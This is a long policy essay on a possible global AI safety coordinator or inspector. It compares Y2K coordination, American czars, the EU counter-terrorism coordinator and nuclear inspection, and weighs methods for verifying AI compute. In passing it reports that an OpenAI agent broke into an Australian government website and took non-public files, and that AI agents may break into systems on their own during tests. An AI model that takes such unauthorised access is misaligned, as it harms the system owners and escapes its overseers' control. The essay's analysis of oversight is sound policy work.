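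Accounts differ on what Guterres asked governments to do, and by when. allAfrica quotes him asking member states to "begin discussions" on the framework, while The Brussels Times reports that he wanted them to establish it by next year. The schedule of meetings leaves room for either. Gill pointed to the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and a Swiss AI summit in June, both of which fall within the year. The Group of 20 summit in Manchester in December would come just after that period.

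Gill said of the framework that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. He told Goldberg that it could help them decide which risks to put first and how to handle those that remain after precautions, for example through insurance or by preparing for some failures. Most of Guterres's list fits this description. Independent oversight fits less easily, because an overseer needs access to the model and such a framework cannot oblige a company to grant it. National laws could, so the framework's strength on oversight would depend on how many governments with frontier developers passed them.

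The summit produced no negotiated text, and the organisers had not planned one. The hosts issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described as a political appeal without firm financial commitments. The appeal named no donors for the $3 billion that Guterres wants for an AI capacity fund. It was unclear which governments had formally joined, and the newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Participants proposed that countries in a region share pools of the processors that AI needs, but no one had yet committed to paying for them.

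Attendance was perhaps the summit's main achievement. Global Issues reported beforehand that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that organisers expected Chinese experts. A treaty conference on frontier AI probably could not have attracted both. The meeting also continued the UN's effort to include countries left out of other AI discussions. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

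Mottley wanted something firmer for her own country. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier laboratory's models in an emergency, she agreed and said that a buyer's right to stop using a product had to be a condition of the sale. Each buying government would hold its own switch, so no global commander is needed. A coordinator could help by drafting a standard contract clause and persuading many small states to insist on it together, since a company could easily refuse Barbados alone.

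### The year 2000 problem

The closest precedent for a global technology coordinator comes from the effort to fix the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that those in banks, power stations and air traffic control would read 2000 as 1900 and fail.

In February 1998 President Bill Clinton put John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office, in charge of the American effort to prepare for the Y2K computer problem. Koskinen chaired a council of more than 30 federal agencies and kept only a small staff. The agencies remained responsible for repairing their own systems. His council set up working groups for about 25 parts of the economy, usually under an agency that already knew the industry. These groups asked trade associations to survey their members.

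He had several things that coordinators often lack. He reported to the president, and everyone knew when the work had to be finished. The budget office published regular reports ranking the agencies by progress, and Congress set aside $3.35 billion in emergency money for federal repairs. The government wanted its most important systems ready by the end of March 1999, nine months early, and about 92 per cent of them were.

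Companies were slower to talk, because an admission that a product might fail could end up as evidence in a lawsuit. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited how honest statements about readiness could be used against those who made them. It also let the government collect information without releasing it to the public or allowing plaintiffs to use it in civil suits. This strongly supports the view that people tell a coordinator more when they have less to fear. But the companies' protection came from a law, and Koskinen's lack of regulatory power had not been enough to reassure them.

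The international effort started later and had far less backing. National coordinators from more than 120 countries met at the UN in December 1998 and asked for a central office. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington in early 1999 with World Bank funding, and an American, Bruce McConnell, directed it. It had no authority over any government. Its small staff organised regional meetings, encouraged countries to publish assessments of their readiness, and connected people who ran the same kind of system in different places. During the date change it collected status reports from national coordinators, so that governments further west could learn, hours before their own midnight, what had happened in New Zealand and Australia. It closed in March 2000.

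No country suffered a major breakdown, though there were many small faults and the Pentagon temporarily lost its ability to process data from some of its spy satellites. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the coordinators. American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, by the Commerce Department's estimate, and most had their own reasons to do so, since a bank that ignored the problem would have damaged itself first. Countries that had done much less also came through well, including Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova, where the State Department had been worried enough to let embassy staff and their families leave. Some of these countries depended less on computers, and late starters could use repairs that others had already paid for. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Those who did the work point out that their tests had found real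 faults, which would have caused failures if nobody had fixed them.

Smaller claims about what the coordinators achieved are easier to defend. Koskinen made it safer for companies to share information, and McConnell's centre gave governments a new way to compare notes. Two differences limit the parallel with AI. The owners of faulty systems in 1999 would have suffered most of the damage themselves, so a coordinator mainly had to help them do what they already wanted. An AI developer can profit from a risky release while much of the harm falls on others. Y2K also had a fixed date and a known remedy, which AI safety lacks.

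### What American czars could do

Koskinen was one of many American officials journalists have called czars, and comparing him with the others helps separate the effects of the job from those of the man. In *Czars in the White House* (2015), the political scientists Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos studied czars for energy, drugs, AIDS and national security, among others. They argue that presidents appoint czars to get around partisan deadlock and to manage a federal government so complicated that no one department can handle a problem alone. The czars' results varied widely.

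William Simon, the energy czar during the oil shortage of 1973 and 1974, could tell companies where to send fuel because Congress had given the president that power and Richard Nixon had passed it on to him. Kristine Gebbie, Clinton's first AIDS policy coordinator, had no comparable authority, and she left after about a year amid complaints from campaigners that she had too little influence.

The drug czars fall in between. Since 1988 their office has had a legal duty to review other agencies' drug budgets and certify whether they are adequate. A director can use this to embarrass a department, as Barry McCaffrey did in 1997 when he refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget because he thought it too small. But the departments still spend the money. Clinton gave the drug czar a cabinet seat in 1993 but cut the office's staff from 146 to 25 the same year, which is a warning against relying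 on a grand title to make up for a small budget.

In *The President's Czars* (2012), Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell define a czar as an official whom the Senate has not confirmed but who makes final decisions, for example on budgets or binding rules. They object that such posts let presidents avoid the accountability that the Constitution requires. This objection does not apply to a coordinator who only advises, unless companies and departments start to treat the advice as orders, so that the official makes decisions in practice. That could happen to a global coordinator with close ties to powerful governments, and there would be no equivalent of the Senate to object.

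### The EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator

A president can tell American departments to cooperate with a czar, but nobody can order states to cooperate. The EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator is therefore a better guide to coordinating states than an American czar is. European leaders created the post in March 2004, two weeks after bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The coordinator works for the Council, where member governments meet, and follows up on what they have agreed to do about terrorism.

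The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator cannot direct any police force or intelligence service, has no significant budget, and cannot propose EU legislation, which is the European Commission's job. National intelligence services share much of their most sensitive material through a club outside the EU's institutions. When the first coordinator, the Dutch politician Gijs de Vries, left in 2007, governments took about six months to replace him, so they apparently did not consider the post very urgent.

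His successor, the Belgian lawyer Gilles de Kerchove, held the post for 14 years and did more with it. He published regular reports on what member states had and had not done. He became a main public source for estimates of how many Europeans had gone to fight in Syria, which helped put the subject on ministers' agendas. He also raised the EU's concerns with governments in the Middle East and North Africa, which liked having one person to deal with.

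His reports also show the limit of the job. In early 2016, after the attacks in Paris, he disclosed in one of them that five member states had supplied over 90 per cent of the previous year's national contributions on confirmed foreign fighters to one of Europol's main databases. A less independent coordinator might not have published this useful finding. But he could not make the other governments contribute, even though they belonged to a union with common courts and shared laws and faced the same enemy. An AI coordinator would be asking rivals for information about a technology in which each hopes to lead.

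### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the latest official to be called a czar. On 4 October 2026, a few days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump chose him to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The force coordinates federal work on AI, reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and is supposed to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

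The force's well-connected members include the vice-president, JD Vance, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. One of its three vice-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water among the subjects the force will examine. It has 120 days to report to Trump, so its findings are due early in 2027. They should cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible costs of too much regulation. The reported charter also includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

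None of these duties lets Clayton license, fine or stop a developer, though he can recommend that Congress or a department act. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, had already called Trump's plan for a czar an attempt to repair the industry's public image. It is too early to tell whether she was right. Clayton's other job may matter more than his new one, because US intelligence agencies have wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India, which cites the Washington Post. If they get it, he will have information about those models that companies did not volunteer.

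### What a global coordinator would need

Coordinators who got results had some leverage over the people they coordinated. Koskinen had the president's backing and a fixed deadline, and others controlled the money on his behalf. De Kerchove had little except information and time, and he achieved less than Koskinen, though more than his formal powers would suggest.

Access to a head of government is the hardest of these to reproduce globally. A department that resists a White House czar knows that the president can overrule it. The UN secretary-general cannot overrule a government, so Gill cannot borrow that authority from him. A global coordinator would need direct access to several leaders at once, including those of the United States and China. Deadlines are also weaker. The one-year target from Bridgetown is useful for planning, but nothing visibly fails on the day if governments miss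 it. Money could help with poorer countries if donors tied support to taking part in incident reporting, but it would not sway a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

That leaves information, which a coordinator can gather and publish with fairly little help. A mandate based on this record might read:

1. Meetings. The coordinator shall convene national regulators and testing institutes at least twice a year, and may put any matter on the agenda without their prior consent.
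2. Incidents. Developers and states may report serious incidents and near misses in confidence. Member states shall not allow a report to serve as evidence against whoever made it. The coordinator shall circulate the lessons without naming the source.
3. Common tests. The coordinator may recommend terms, tests and capability thresholds. Each national regulator shall adopt a recommendation within six months or publish its reasons for refusing.
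4. Progress. Twice a year the coordinator shall publish what each member state and participating company has promised, and whether it has done it.
5. Access. The coordinator shall report in person to the members' heads of government every year, and may write to any of them at any time.
6. Expiry. The post shall end after five years unless the members renew it.

The clause on incidents follows the American Y2K law, and the progress reports follow de Kerchove's. The rule on common tests obliges a government only to give an answer, which is about as far as a coordinator's mandate can go without becoming a power to command. Even this modest version would need some legislation, because an international official's promise of confidentiality does not bind a court in California. Member states would have to write the protection into their own law, worded to cover the report but not the accident itself,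 so that people harmed by a system could still sue on other evidence.

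## The case against a single global official

Nobody has formally proposed a global AI safety czar, so few people have written against one. Critics have instead argued against global agencies, rules and regulators. Some of their arguments would rule out any worldwide body, while others apply only to an official who could give orders, or to choosing one person over a group.

### Too many problems for one office

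Ryan Nabil, of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that AI raises too many different problems for one agency. His examples are autonomous weapons, facial recognition in countries with poor human rights records, and the lack of AI capacity in poorer countries. These belong to arms control, human rights and economic development, and each field needs its own approach.

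He also rejects the comparison with nuclear inspection. Nuclear energy depends on reactors and fissile material, and a handful of states dominate it. AI depends more on data, software and skills, which are easier to get, and private firms do much of the work. Governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, but experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. States disagree even on narrow questions. In 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution that stressed the need to understand autonomous weapons, but five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it.

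Nabil's comparison is weakest for frontier models. Training one takes many specialised chips, which are physical and expensive, and Kerry and colleagues noted that until the end of 2024 only a few countries and large companies could afford this. Nabil also accepts that some problems may eventually need new institutions.

Other critics go further and see the regime complex, the present jumble of overlapping bodies, as an advantage. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three reasons. Separate bodies can work on several problems at once. Membership can vary, so that every state joins a scientific assessment while a small group of capable states handles a dangerous use. And governments can begin with declarations and shared norms without waiting for treaties, which the paper describes as impossible for now on many AI issues.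 Climate policy already works like this, with a UN convention, a separate treaty on the ozone layer, a scientific panel, several funds, and coalitions of cities and banks.

Kerry and his colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, compare this arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body. Loosely connected organisations maintain its standards, and when one route fails, traffic takes another. Similarly, several AI forums can try different approaches, and if one collapses the others carry on. Kerry and his colleagues admit that the internet is also a warning, because engineers had to add security and privacy later. That was tolerable for a network of websites, but it would be a poor way to handle an AI model that could cause irreversible harm on release.

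Networks also take work to maintain. If each of the ten founding members of the International Network dealt separately with every other, they would have 45 relationships to manage, compared with ten if they worked through a central office. The Carnegie researchers also acknowledge that a regime complex has no "high-level conductor", so gaps and duplication go unnoticed and nobody can easily hold governments to account. They propose negotiating shared principles to reduce the problem. But such a conductor would closely resemble the coordinator that Marchant and Wallach wanted.

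In 2024 the Carnegie researchers thought the search for a single institution had faded. It has since revived, but they were right to expect several bodies. After the UN's high-level week in 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described three efforts advancing in parallel: groups of like-minded states, a limited arrangement between Washington and Beijing for handling AI incidents, and newer UN processes open to every country. The existence of these efforts does not show that they are enough together.

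This is a good objection to an official or agency responsible for all of AI. It is much weaker against a post limited to frontier models, and it supports having a coordinator who leaves specialist work to others.

### What centralising would gain and lose

The most careful account of the choice predates ChatGPT. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at how other international regimes had fared and treated centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. Their main considerations, applied to a global AI official, look like this:

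| Consideration | What happened in another field | What it suggests for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Fear of breaking WTO rules led the drafters of environmental treaties to avoid trade measures | Other bodies would take account of a central office, even outside its own subject |
| Efficiency | Overlapping environmental agreements meant separate meetings, reports and secretariats | Small states and campaign groups could follow one office more easily than a dozen forums |
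| Slowness | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force | An inspecting official might start work long after the models that prompted the treaty |
| Brittleness | The International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules | A mandate written for today's models could be hard to rewrite |
| Breadth against depth | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote | Strong powers would probably mean fewer members |

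Scattered authority can also produce contradictions. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of chemicals that damage it. Hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, so one environmental treaty was worsening a problem that another was meant to address. Governments took nearly thirty years to amend the protocol to fix this.

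Centralising takes time because it involves more parties with more at stake. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues add that agreement on a new technology is especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than others, or when companies know far more than governments. Both are true of AI. After the Security Council's 2025 debate, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that technology now evolves faster than diplomats can reach consensus.

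Slowness is mainly a problem for an official who needs a treaty. States can also make an institution less brittle by setting expiry dates, renegotiating its terms regularly, or building it from separate modules that they can replace one at a time. Cihon and his colleagues therefore put more weight on an institution's design than on whether it is centralized. They most feared a central body that survived without being effective, because governments could cite it as a reason to reject better proposals.

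They recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, cooperated, and filled gaps on their own before deciding whether to centralise. Six years later, the national institutes run joint tests, but no one has taken on checking compliance worldwide.

### Governments should keep control

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has argued for national control at the UN Security Council two years in a row. On 24 September 2025, according to the UN transcript, he told the Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control". He thought broad regulation would stifle innovation, encourage centralisation, and make it more likely that someone would use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He listed a fixation on "so-called existential risk" among the dangers to progress.

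He proposed instead to export American AI so that allies could build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with it. A country that ran its ministries on imported models would still depend on the supplier, so its sovereignty would be limited. Other speakers at the debate wanted global rules for that reason. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, called for a global framework to restrain the few countries and companies "wielding such immense power", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

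Kratsios held to his position in New Delhi in February 2026, where Common Dreams quoted him rejecting "bureaucracies and centralized control". On 23 September, the Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which chaired the Council that month, called the meeting, arguing that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use in cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

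Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an agreement banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification, and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). None of these requires a single official. Kratsios nevertheless treated the discussion as a step toward one authority. He said international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" (News, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026) and that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He wanted each country to pass its own laws. The Council should help governments build expertise, he said, because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" (The Indian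 Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

Russia agrees about national control, though for different reasons. In 2025 its delegate complained that Western states were overrepresented on the Council and would use it to protect their technological lead, but he supported a coordinating role for the UN as a whole. In 2026 his colleague said that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, according to 尚 and 谭's Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted more international cooperation but attacked attempts by "certain major Powers" to keep their lead through monopoly.

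The American position rests on a belief that falling behind is more dangerous than moving too fast. Trump told the General Assembly the day before the 2026 meeting that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and that he would not stifle its growth. A country that obeyed an official's order to pause could lose the better weapons, the better defences and the profits to a rival that ignored it.

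Some evidence supports the worry about restrictions. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to help fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. An official who limited what models could do might leave defenders worse off than attackers. But Hugging Face could avoid the restrictions only because they did not apply to the Chinese model, so its experience is a better argument for common rules with exceptions for defenders than for having no rules.

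The best reply to Kratsios is that control over one's own territory does not keep out harm that starts elsewhere. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* answered his 2025 speech with the examples of a pandemic caused by a weapon made abroad with AI's help and a self-replicating cyberthreat. It added that a race gives the country in second place a strong reason to cripple the leader's AI development before it is too late. On the day Kratsios spoke in 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and obtained non-public files, which Australia's right to make its own laws had not prevented. Trump's point about falling behind counts against limiting the United States alone much more than it counts against the verified common limit that Scher and colleagues want.

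Kratsios's objection applies to any global body that could bind states, whether a person or a committee ran it. In principle it leaves room for a coordinator who circulates good practice, which he recommends. But the warning about drift would apply to that coordinator too, because publishing a government's broken promises can look like a first step toward control.

### Enforcing existing laws

Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch objected to the Finnish-Norwegian call on more practical grounds. He wants governments to enforce the laws they already have. Spielkamp is no ally of the White House, but Kratsios also pointed to existing measures, telling the Security Council that Washington had clarified which current law enforcement tools apply to harmful uses of AI.

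European law provides some of the enforcement power that Spielkamp wants. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine reaches €1 billion at a turnover of about €33 billion, which Google and Microsoft each exceed many times over. A company's board would take notice of a fine that large sooner than it would a UN declaration.

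The laws against hacking are harder to use. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. When an AI agent breaks in by itself during a test, a prosecutor may struggle to show that anyone at the company intended it. Australia could investigate the June intrusion under its own law, but it would depend on American help because the staff and records it would need are mostly in California. The Trump administration says it wants to balance innovation and safety, but it describes its approach as "permissionless innovation", which does not suggest that it is eager to prosecute the leading laboratories.

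A global post could distract people from this work. Cihon and his colleagues thought centralisation could use up scarce political attention and take discussion away from bodies with experience. Ministers have limited time, and a company facing a new national law could ask legislators to wait for the treaty. But diplomats and prosecutors are different people, and nothing discussed at the UN prevents the Commission from opening a case. A coordinator could even help enforcement by making sure that a regulator in Canberra heard about an incident in California.

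Spielkamp is right that governments should not suspend enforcement while they negotiate an inspecting official's powers. But his argument gives little reason to oppose a coordinator, and it does not address the most serious dangers, because fines come after the harm and some harm would be too large for any company to pay for.

### One office as a target

Governments and companies would have reason to seek control of an official strong enough to restrain AI developers. An official with inspection powers would know where the world's AI chips were, which models had dangerous abilities, and what weaknesses inspectors had found. A government that controlled the official could delay a rival's training run on invented grounds. A large company could press for safety requirements that its smaller competitors could not afford. Russia's delegate raised a version of this concern in 2025, when he asked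 who would decide which uses of AI were responsible and predicted that a small group of countries would.

Cihon and his colleagues point out that centralisation can make capture easier, because lobbyists need to influence only one institution. They cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The organisation's own reviewers later criticised its handling of conflicts of interest but found no evidence of malfeasance, so the episode illustrates how easily suspicion can arise as much as it illustrates capture. An AI official would be especially open to suspicion, because many of the people qualified to judge a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one.

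Supporters of the post can reply that scattered bodies are also open to capture, since powerful states and companies, unlike small countries, can afford to send people to every forum. Power over AI is also already concentrated. Bengio warned the Council in 2025 that AI could enable a "disproportionate" concentration of economic, political or military power, and the following year Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. An official whom governments could question and replace might be less dangerous than a few executives whom they could not, provided the rules for appointment and dismissal worked.

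Whether a group would be safer than a person depends on how the group votes and on what those who capture it want. Suppose, for illustration, that each official has a one-in-ten chance of being under improper influence, independently of the others. A single official is then compromised 10 per cent of the time. On a panel of three where two votes decide, at least two members are compromised only 2.8 per cent of the time. If the panel must be unanimous, a company that wants to prevent a halt needs to influence only one member, and at least one is compromised 27.1 per cent of the time. A board with vetoes would protect the public from reckless orders, but companies will usually want inaction, and they could find the board easier to paralyse than one person. Both panels are also less safe than these figures suggest, because a government that can threaten one member can often threaten the others.

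This is the most direct objection to having a single official, and it is strongest if that person can order a halt alone. A small panel deciding by majority would keep much of the speed and be harder to corrupt. A coordinator would have less power to abuse, since they could not stop anyone's training run. But a captured coordinator could still leave an embarrassing incident out of the lessons sent to other countries. Those countries might never find out unless their own regulators also received the original reports.

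## Whether the official could find out the facts

A coordinator would need facts to warn other countries, and an inspecting official would need them before ordering anyone to stop. Companies and governments hold most of those facts and may not want to share them. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem longest. The IAEA (2022) dates its first inspection in the field to 1962.

### How nuclear inspection works

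The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections and other checks, called safeguards. The state does most of the counting. According to a tutorial by NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear security, a national accounting authority measures how much nuclear material the country receives, produces, ships and loses. The state reports its holdings and facilities to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the report with what they find.

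The comparison resembles a shop's stocktaking. Inspectors take the amount a plant held at the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out, and set the result against what they measure on site. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant started with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, received 200 and shipped 150, so it should hold 550. If inspectors measure 547, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms. Somebody may have stolen it, but material also sticks to pipes, and every scale has an error. If the combined standard error of the measurements is 2 kilograms, a gap of 3 is unremarkable, while a gap of 10 would need explaining.

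Inspectors also know how large a loss matters. The IAEA's benchmark, the "significant quantity", is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough to make a bomb. Accounting alone cannot detect a loss that small at a very large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go missing without exceeding the margin of error. The IAEA therefore also installs tamper-proof seals and cameras, which reveal whether anyone has opened a container or moved material between visits.

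Inspectors make ad hoc inspections to check a state's initial declaration, then routine inspections of the declared plants. If the director general thinks the state's information is inadequate, he can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places beyond those plants. The agency has hardly ever used this power. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992 to expose what its former communist government had done, and North Korea refused one the following year.

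A state can pass routine inspections while running an undeclared plant, as Iraq did in the 1980s. IAEA findings there after the 1991 Gulf War led to the Additional Protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997. States that accept it must also report on uranium mines, some research, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for particles of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, and by September 2021, 132 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had ratified one, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

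When the director general cannot verify a state's declarations, he reports this to the agency's board of 35 governments. The board can find the state in breach of its agreement and refer it to the Security Council, but the agency cannot force its way into a building at any stage.

### North Korea, Iraq and Iran

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In May the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. Plutonium slowly produces americium as it ages, so the proportion of the two indicates when the plutonium was separated. Samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon laboratory pointed to several occasions rather than one. American satellite photographs also showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores.

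Hans Blix, then the director general, asked for a special inspection of both waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April, and the Council asked North Korea to reconsider, without imposing sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994, but inspectors still had not seen the waste sites when that deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found within months that the declaration was false, but they never got the access they needed to establish how far it was from the truth.

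In Iraq, inspectors had far stronger rights, because the country had just lost a war. In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission, UNSCOM, and an IAEA team could enter any site, copy documents and destroy what they found. They supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. When a team found papers on nuclear weapon design in September 1991, Iraqi soldiers held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

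Even so, Iraq concealed its biological weapons programme until July 1995. It admitted only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August that it had loaded germs and toxins into bombs and warheads. UNSCOM left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Newspapers soon reported that American intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, which gave Iraq a reason to keep inspectors out.

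Blix led a new commission, UNMOVIC, which carried out 731 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few old, empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search teams concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stocks years before. The inspectors had been right, but they could not make governments believe their reports.

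Iran has varied how much access it gives inspectors. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016, under its nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped in February 2021. It could stop because it had never ratified the protocol.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it the next day. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the visit never took place, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). By November inspectors were back at several undamaged sites (Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*). A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September inspectors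 visited the Bushehr power plant but no other facility, and the IAEA's board sent Iran's case to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The main uncertainty is what happened to Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency estimates was 440.9 kilograms on the day of the first attack. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he suggested that the agency probably wanted access to measure how well American weapons had worked.

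Rafael Grossi, the current director general, can still report something useful. He told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged plants, and he has told his board that he cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, which is different from accusing Iran of doing so. An AI official would need to maintain the same distinction in public while politicians and journalists tried to blur it.

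In all three countries, inspectors relied on information from elsewhere, including satellite photographs, a defector and an exile group. An official who could only visit declared sites would probably have missed much of what mattered.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides an apparently stronger tool. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state at short notice, and the accused state may not refuse. The treaty body's executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters majority, as NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes. No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and none is known to have done so since. For years, the United States accused Iran of violating the convention but did not request one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020)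 considers how to use one after the April 2018 gas attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people, and uses the phrase "uncharted territory" in its subtitle.

Governments have reasons not to accuse one another of violations. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the violation, an inspection that finds nothing clears the accused, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. An AI official should therefore be able to start an inspection without waiting for a government's accusation.

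### What an inspector could count in AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divided the problem much as nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors would have to check that a developer's declared uses of computing power were what it claimed, and also that it had no undeclared ones. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not yet gone through formal peer review. It describes six ways to check, each of which could in principle work alone:

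| Method | How it would work | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data moving between chips | Needs research, though some versions could fit existing chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place | Needs research and separate trusted computers |
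| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to use; depends on how many staff take part and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Close to ready; depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties; outsiders find the results hard to check |

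The methods that work now depend mostly on people. In their working paper, Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in all six methods, but they expect determined cheats to get round the three hardware methods until much more research has been done. They do not claim that the other three are reliable. In Iraq, inspectors took four years to uncover the biological weapons programme through interviews and intelligence, even though they had rights that no AI company or state is likely to grant.

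Chips and data centres are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, because few companies make the most advanced chips and a large data centre's power lines and cooling equipment make it hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes locating chips, setting aside those that could not support a large training run, and checking the rest. Satellite images and company records already make it feasible to find the largest sites.

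Small sites are much harder to find. The MIRI draft treaty would leave up to 16 H100 chips undeclared. Sixteen of them draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so no satellite would find a site slightly over the limit. Inspectors would have to trace chips from the factory through each sale, including chips that smugglers had already moved. Counting chips is also less useful because models can be copied, and someone who steals a finished model doesn't need the chips that trained it.

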